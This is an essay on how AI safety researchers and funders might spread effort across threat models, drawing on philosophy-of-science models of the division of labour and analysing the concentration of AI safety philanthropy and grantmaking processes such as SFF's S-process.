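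People who work only on what they believe in therefore do little harm as long as they form their beliefs independently. Shared mentors reduce ten choices to two, and a shared funder can have a similar effect if everyone writes proposals to suit its criteria. Krakovna credits an early grant programme from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, with encouraging people from different backgrounds to enter AI safety. These people are more likely to choose independently.

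The pursuit of prestige can lead researchers to spread out or to cluster. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) defends the priority rule, which gives credit to whoever makes a discovery first and little to anyone close behind. He argues that the rule is especially good at distributing researchers among research programmes when a second success adds little for society. Someone who joins a crowded programme will probably not be first, so ambitious people have a reason to look elsewhere.

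That reason is weaker if coming second earns nearly as much credit as winning. Stein (2021) compared the winners and losers of races between teams in structural biology. The losing teams were only 2.5% less likely to publish and received 20% fewer citations. If everyone else on the successful approach gets 80% as much credit as the winner, each of ten people working on X can expect 49% of a full prize, while someone who left to work alone on Y could expect 15%. Nobody would then leave, and the field's chance of success would be back at 60%. Losing a race to make one particular discovery isn't quite the same as sharing an approach, but these figures suggest that the incentive to avoid a crowd may be much weaker than Kitcher's prize-seekers would need in order to spread out.

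Strevens (2013) later examined, in *Herding and the quest for credit*, why credit may not achieve the ideal result, in which promising new ideas get explored and fashionable but overcrowded ones lose resources. Rubin and Schneider (2020) argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that the way news of a discovery spreads through a community undermines the view of the rule as a fair reward that divides scientific work well.

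A further criticism matters more in AI safety. *Novelty versus Replicability* argues that the priority rule discourages scientists from checking whether findings can be replicated, even though the case for the rule assumes that they can. Kitcher's model similarly assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. If a team announces a method for detecting schemers, nobody can tell at once whether it works, because a good schemer would also produce a clean result. A second team that tests the method does valuable work but will get less credit than the first.

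In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) argues that a good division of work depends on institutions as well as this kind of invisible hand. In AI safety, those institutions include the fellowships and funders that decide which newcomers can stay.

### Whether researchers can communicate too much

Even a field that starts out divided may agree too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with a model that *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains using doctors and drugs. An old drug works half the time, and a new one is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better and sees the results of the doctors they are in contact with. The group gets evidence about the new drug only while someone is prescribing it. If the new drug is better but happens to have a run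 of bad results, everyone may stop prescribing it, and then no new evidence can correct the mistake.

Zollman found that when every doctor sees everyone's results, the group agrees faster but is more often wrong. If each doctor hears from only two others, misleading results from bad luck take longer to spread, and someone is more likely to keep testing the new drug.

His historical example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. The study had used a stain that doesn't show the responsible bacterium well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall eventually revived the idea and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. The 1954 study seemed careful and convinced nearly everyone in the field, so researchers could abandon the idea without anyone behaving badly.

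Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's model with many different settings, at least 10,000 times for each. In Zollman's version, the better drug worked 50.1% of the time and the other worked 50% of the time. They found that less communication helped only when learning was especially hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and a very small difference between the options. In easier cases, less communication slowed learning and had no particular benefit. They think such models show what might happen in a real community, and that a result deserves further study mainly if it still holds when the model is changed or if its conditions are known to hold.

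The general claim that variety helps a group has broader support. Smaldino and colleagues (2023) argue from several kinds of model that whatever keeps a group exploring different solutions for longer improves the solution it finally settles on. Wu finds that if everyone always copies the best solution available, the group can get stuck with a poor one. People who adopt solutions that are merely better than their own preserve more variety, but only if they don't learn from one another too often.

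Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, object that Kitcher and Strevens assume scientists can work out how much they would contribute to each project. In their simulation, scientists know only what they have explored or seen others explore. "Followers", who favour what others have already found, did worse than scientists who ignored everybody else. "Mavericks", who avoid approaches that others have tried, did far better than both, and their presence made followers more productive. But in the simulation, trying a new approach takes no longer than following a known one, whereas a real researcher who changes approach may need new training and equipment.

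Some parts of AI safety probably meet the conditions for Zollman's effect. Few people work on C, and evidence about schemers more capable than today's systems is scarce, so one discouraging paper could end a line of work that deserved more time. But deliberately limiting communication would have serious drawbacks, especially if powerful AI is only a few years away. Separate teams can get some of the benefit by working independently for a while and then comparing results. The Event Horizon Telescope's four imaging teams worked independently before showing one another their pictures of a black hole.

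### Choosing a threat model for a career

Kitcher treats his ten researchers as interchangeable, but real researchers differ in skill, and those differences can outweigh differences in neglectedness. On the earlier staff figures, the next person would do between 1.2 and 4.6 times as much good on C as on B. A researcher who is twice as productive on B should therefore choose B at the low end of that range and C at the high end. Someone trained in economics and someone trained in reading neural networks could easily each be more than twice as productive as the other on work that suits their training, so they should often choose differently even if they agree about everything else.

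Who would otherwise do the work matters too. Suppose a researcher could do 10 units of good in a sought-after job on B, where the next-best applicant would do 9, or 3 units in a job on C that nobody else would take. Taking the job on B adds only 1 unit there, but the applicant who loses it will probably do something useful elsewhere. The researcher should choose B over C only if that other work is worth more than 2 units. Most people can't estimate these numbers well, but they can test their fit by trying the work for a few months, which is a reason to give fit more weight.

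A researcher can also have good reason to work on a threat model they think is probably wrong. Someone who gives C a 15% chance thinks the work will probably be wasted, but may still contribute more there than anywhere else. Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it. People who care only about reaching the truth themselves have no reason to pursue a theory they think is false. Pursuing it becomes reasonable once they see themselves as part of a community that needs someone to do so.

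One of Kitcher's historical examples is the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be true. In the 1920s and 1930s, Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing it even though geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Another example is Joseph Priestley, who kept defending phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were wrongly thought to release, after nearly every other chemist had given it up. Kitcher thinks the scientific community was better off for having such people, even if it was unreasonable of Priestley to persist for so long.

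Both men believed in their work, and a sceptic might not have done it as well. Someone who gives their own threat model a 15% chance may stop after the first bad result or have trouble recruiting colleagues. Kitcher lists perseverance and personal investment among the traits that can bring a community closer to the best division of work. On this view, researchers should mostly follow their convictions, and the field should get its variety by recruiting people who disagree.

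But conviction matters less when almost nobody is working on an approach. Even if a sceptic counted as only half a researcher, that person would add about 9 points as the only one on Y, compared with 0.06 as the tenth on X. Conviction can also be a drawback, because people who have built a career on a threat model find it harder to notice evidence against it and may present it to newcomers as more certain than it is. In Zollman's models, stubborn researchers help a group explore for longer, but if they are also poorly connected, the group may never agree on the right answer. A sceptic who works on C because someone should is probably better placed to say when it has failed.

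Working on something improbable is also riskier for the researcher than for the field. A risk-neutral funder can accept that most of its projects on C will achieve nothing, but a person whose only project fails may struggle to find another job. Learning methods that are useful for several threat models reduces this risk, though it may sacrifice some of the depth that made specialising worthwhile.

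A person who specialises in a neglected cause can help society as a whole diversify. Putting everything they have into the most underfunded part of society's ideal portfolio brings the actual portfolio closer to the ideal than copying the ideal proportions would. If 2% of AI safety researchers work on C and the right figure is 10%, a newcomer who spends all their time on C does much more to close the gap than one who spends a tenth of it.

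This argument supports specialising completely only while the gap lasts. If enough newcomers reason the same way from the same figures, they will overfill the gap, just as all ten researchers would by switching to Y on the same day. The argument also depends on the ideal share being right. Someone who believes society should spend 10% of its effort on a cause because they enjoy working on it can use the same argument to justify a career that does very little good.

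## One dominant funder or several independent ones

Researchers can spread across threat models only if someone pays them to, and Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the philanthropic money in AI safety. It spreads that money over many projects, which limits the damage if one fails, but a single organisation still judges which projects are worth funding.

Would the field gain more if Coefficient Giving doubled in size, or if a second funder of the same size appeared? The case for a second funder is mostly about mistakes and dependence. Every grantmaker has blind spots, and when one funder dominates, a project in its blind spot may get nothing from anyone. A grantee with one large funder can lose most of its income because one programme officer changes their mind, so it has a reason to plan its work around what that officer will like. A single organisation is also unlikely to be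 equally good at judging $100,000 grants and $100 million ones. The case for doubling is that Coefficient Giving already has experienced staff, whereas a new funder would probably make worse grants at first and try to hire those same people.

### How concentrated the money is

People who want a second large funder claim that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost anyone else. The estimates in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* support this.

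| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Coefficient Giving's 2026 total as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | – |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 4 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 5 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 10 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | 10 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | 16 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | 22 |

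In 2025 the only exception was Longview, which advises wealthy donors and moved about a seventh as much. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns part of OpenAI, should become another. Coefficient Giving's share, counting the smaller funders that the table leaves out, falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. Economists measure concentration by dividing one by the sum of the squared shares, which gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. On these figures, AI safety had the equivalent of 1.8 such funders in 2025 and will have about 3 in 2026.

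The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain of these numbers. In June it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", its name for work on the risks of AI, but by November it had not published a list of them. If it gave only the $130 million, Coefficient Giving's share would be 58% instead of 54%. Some of the other funders' money also comes from Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors. He is paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Counting that money with Coefficient Giving's raises its share from 54% to 56%.

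A funder's share of total funding can also understate how much grantees depend on it. If Coefficient Giving had turned down Resolution's request for $160 million, Resolution would have had few alternatives, because only two other funders, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, expect to give more than that in all of 2026.

Relying on one funder is risky because funders sometimes disappear, as the charitable fund of the crypto exchange FTX did in 2022. Suppose a large funder has a 5% chance each year of leaving the field. With one funder, the field has a 5% chance of losing all its money. With two equal and independent funders, it has a 0.25% chance of losing everything and a 9.5% chance of losing half. The average loss of money is the same, but if the good done grows with the square root of the money spent, losing half the money reduces the good done by only 29%. The average loss of good therefore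 falls from 5% to 3%. The head of an animal charity says in KSL's report that effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their giving, have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

### What a second opinion changes

Suppose a funder rejects 40% of good projects and accepts 10% of harmful ones. A second funder has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first's. A good project goes unfunded only if both reject it, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). A harmful project goes ahead if either accepts it, which happens 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

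| Who decides | Good projects that get no money | Harmful projects that get money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 40% | 10% |
| Two funders, either can act alone | 16% | 19% |
| Three funders, any can act alone | 6% | 27% |
| Three funders, two must agree | 35% | 3% |

The rising numbers in the last column are an example of the unilateralist's curse, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. If ten careful, well-meaning funders estimate the value of a harmful project, some estimates will be too high, and the funder with the highest one pays for it.

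The unilateralist's curse matters for grants that could do harm with only one funder. Examples are grants for research whose publication would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, a technique that makes AI systems more capable as well as safer, and a political campaign that turns one party against AI safety. The curse hardly matters for a project whose worst outcome is wasted money, such as an attempt to read a network's internal activity that might find nothing.

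The best number of funders depends on how much damage harmful projects do. Suppose 10 out of 100 proposals are harmful and the funders can afford everything they approve. A second funder adds about 22 good projects and 0.9 harmful ones, so it's worth having unless a harmful project does more than 24 times as much harm as a good one does good. A third adds fewer than nine good projects and 0.8 harmful ones, which lowers the limit to about 11 times. This favours a handful of funders over dozens, but it doesn't justify having only one, because a lone funder also accepts harmful projects and has no other funder to dissuade it.

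Requiring two of three funders to agree means fewer bad projects are funded and fewer good ones rejected than with a lone funder. The improvement for good projects is small, so a mixed arrangement is probably best. Funders could act alone when the worst outcome is waste, and ask for a second approval when a grant could do lasting harm. Bostrom and his co-authors similarly argued for a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone give weight to what the others think.

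The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) took a step in this direction in 2026 by inviting nine outside participants to give non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of benefit and harm was in dispute. The round ended with 115 grants, so such disputes aren't rare.

All these figures assume that the funders judge projects independently. If the second funder copied the first funder's decisions half the time, good projects would go unfunded 28% of the time instead of 16%, and harmful ones would get money 14.5% of the time instead of 19%. A large funder could try to get the benefit of a second judgement internally by giving two teams separate budgets, which would help if the teams really disagreed. But the teams would share a chief executive and a hiring process, and both would lose their money if the organisation failed.

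### When each donor waits for the other

Several funders can also crowd one another out. If donor 1 gives $10 million to a project that donor 2 was about to fund, the project gets no more than it would have anyway, and donor 2 has $10 million to spend on something else. Donor 1 has in effect paid for donor 2's next choice. This does little harm if the donors agree on what is second best, but a donor who thinks the other's next choice is worthless has a reason to wait for the other to give first.

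Suppose each donor has $10 million, and both want a test for deceptive AI systems that costs $10 million. Each values the test at 10 units of good. Each also has a favourite project that does good in proportion to what they spend on it. For $10 million, it would do 8 units by their own standard and none by the other donor's. The first number in each cell is donor 1's result.

| | Donor 2 pays for the test | Donor 2 funds a favourite |
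|---|---|---|
| Donor 1 pays for the test | 10, 10 | 10, 18 |
| Donor 1 funds a favourite | 18, 10 | 8, 8 |

If donor 2 won't pay for the test, donor 1 should, because it would get 10 units instead of 8. But donor 1 would get 18 if donor 2 paid. Donor 2 faces the same choice, so both may wait. If each decided at random, using odds that neither could gain by changing, each would pay 20% of the time and the test would go unfunded 64% of the time. Splitting the cost would give each donor 14 units, because each would get the test and half of a favourite project.

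The standoff is worse if the favourites are worth 12 units instead of 8. Neither donor would then pay for the test alone, whatever the other did, even though splitting the cost would give each of them 16 units instead of 12. A single funder with $20 million that cared about all three projects would avoid the problem, which is an advantage of concentration.

Donors can try to break a standoff with a conditional promise. Donor 1 could offer to pay for half of the test if donor 2 pays for the other half, and to fund the favourite otherwise. Donor 2 gets 14 units by accepting and at most 10 by refusing. But if donor 2 refuses, donor 1 would do better by breaking the promise and paying for the whole test. Donor 2 may guess this and hold out, so the offer works best if donor 1 makes it publicly and has a reputation to lose.

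Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and original donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), uses such promises. He offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform, if other funders gave another $10 million, and the launch announcement listed about $14 million from others. In 2025 SFF also introduced matching pledges, which pay out only when other donors contribute. They made up about $9.7 million of that year's $34.3 million round, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

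### Ways to combine several judgements

SFF distributes its money through the S-process, short for "simulation process". It works in four steps:

1. Each recommender, an outside evaluator, draws a marginal-return curve for each applicant, like those used earlier to split the $100 million.
2. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
3. The donor states, with similar curves, how valuable it is to defer to each recommender.
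4. Software simulates many ways of delegating the money and proposes grants, which the donor can adjust.

SFF's process lets a recommender back an applicant that the others reject. Suppose three recommenders rate project P at 9, 0 and 0 units per dollar, and all rate project Q at 4. P averages 3, so a committee that averages its members' scores would fund Q first. If each recommender controls some money, the first one funds P. This preserves minority views but exposes the fund to the unilateralist's curse, since P may score 9 only because one recommender has misjudged it. SFF therefore gives some of the money to a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which averages everyone's curves.

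The 2025 results show how much the choice of judge can matter. SFF had six recommenders in its Main Track and three each in its Freedom and Fairness Tracks. MIRI, the theoretical research group discussed earlier, got $1.61 million, of which the Main Track recommended $46,000 and the Freedom Track $1.56 million. Kulveit's research group, which works on gradual loss of influence (model C), got $17,000 from the Main Track and $689,000 from the Freedom Track. FAR AI, a technical research group, got most of its $919,000 from the averaged recommender. These amounts exaggerate the disagreement if one track recommended less for a group because another had already covered it. Still, a fund that relied on the Main Track alone might have given much less to work on model C.

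In 2026 SFF planned to give the Main Track the largest budget, $10–20 million, because its grants were meant to serve many values (*SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*). The Main Track directed $13.5 million, but the Freedom Track, which SFF had expected to direct $2–4 million, directed $31.2 million. So the process can give a view far more money than its organisers expected. It also caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and some applications that evaluators had recommended didn't go through.

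Regranting is simpler. A donor gives several people their own budgets, and each can make grants without anyone else's approval. This is fast and suits small, unusual projects, but it is also where the unilateralist's curse is strongest. SFF has about 40 people who can make quick "speculation grants". If all 40 saw the same harmful proposal and each had an independent 10% chance of approving it, the chance that at least one did would be over 98%.

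| Programme | Who decides | Latest size |
|---|---|---|
| SFF 2026 Main Round | 12 recommenders in three tracks | $63.1m in 115 grants |
| SFF speculation grants | About 40 people, with $400,000–500,000 each | About $20m in combined budgets |
| Lightcone Commons | 15 part-time evaluators | About $45m expected in the first round |
| Manifund, a public regranting platform | Regrantors and individual donors | $7.1m to about 167 projects by 1 November 2026 |
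| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | One government-run selection | £27m in total funding, 60 projects so far |

The Alignment Project pools its backers' money more than their judgements. The backers include OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute, and the first round drew applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI. Pooling the money resolves the standoff between funders, because none of them has to guess who will pay. But if the selection process wrongly rejects a good project, the applicants can't try the other backers through the same programme, so for them the pool acts as one funder.

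SFF makes it easier for other donors to correct its mistakes. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond those Tallinn funded. Other donors can see where money is still short and use SFF's evaluations without accepting Tallinn's priorities.

### The new donors of 2026

The number of large funders could soon grow because AI companies' employees and investors have become very rich. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, September 2026) reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said donors would spend roughly $40 billion a year if they used 10% of those assets annually, as Ransohoff had assumed. That would be four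 or five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

Of those listings, only Anthropic's has happened. OpenAI's plans are on hold, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a listing this year because of concerns about AI safety, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate, which consists of about $80 billion in a new company fund, $23 billion in shares that employees have pledged, and $53 billion in shares that Anthropic would add to match those pledges. This excludes the 80% of their equity that the co-founders have promised to give away.

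Much of the money will arrive slowly or go elsewhere. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. The first commitment from Anthropic's fund is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. The OpenAI Foundation held a stake worth around $130 billion in March and has pledged a combined $25 billion to health and AI resilience, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation is also giving $50 million to 163 community organisations, such as local news and arts groups (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

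Donors whose wealth and views come from the same companies may not make AI safety funding more diverse. Someone who chose to work at Anthropic probably believes that a company can make advanced AI safe while building it, and so is more likely to fund technical research than a campaign to stop AI development. Such a donor also has a conflict of interest, because a halt would reduce the value of their remaining shares. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, by Sultan and Shah, reports that Anthropic has said none of the fund's equity will pay for lobbying or political contributions, which rules out one of the kinds of work that a technical funder is most likely to overlook.

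However, the source of a donor's money doesn't determine their views. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 (Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*), yet his priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation-matching programme (Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*), and these more than 2,500 potential donors may not all agree with their employer. The company's funding for research on workers could also help with model C, which technical funders have neglected, although studying jobs covers only part of how people might lose influence.

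The older funders' wealth depends on the same companies too. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic and moved his stake into a non-profit, so the amount the non-profit can give still depends on Anthropic's share price. A fall in that price would shrink several funders' budgets at once. This dependence could help safety work, because AI shares will probably be worth most while AI is advancing quickly, when safety research is urgent. But an accident that made investors sell would cut budgets just as demand for that research rose. The Astralis Foundation offers some protection against this, because it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

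Whether the new money makes the field less concentrated depends mainly on who the donors ask to spend it. If they added $2 billion a year to AI safety and gave it all to Coefficient Giving, its share of the field's funding would rise from 54% to 78%. If they gave it all to others, its share would fall to 26%. Berger doesn't expect Coefficient Giving to become overwhelmingly dominant, and calls Anthropic's donors a bunch of individuals whose plans nobody can predict.

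Delegating to Coefficient Giving can save a busy donor work. Tuna, its co-founder, says in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that many donors don't want to build a foundation and a strategy from scratch, and she set up the organisation partly to spare them from doing so. But Coefficient Giving has also asked for more independent funders. In its 2025 appeal to other donors, it said it could typically point them to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as its main donors' marginal grants in AI safety.

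If new organisations hire from the old ones, counting them will overstate how much independence they add. The OpenAI Foundation recruited its head of life sciences from Coefficient Giving. In July it also hired Michael Belinsky, who had led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, another funder in the field. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor.
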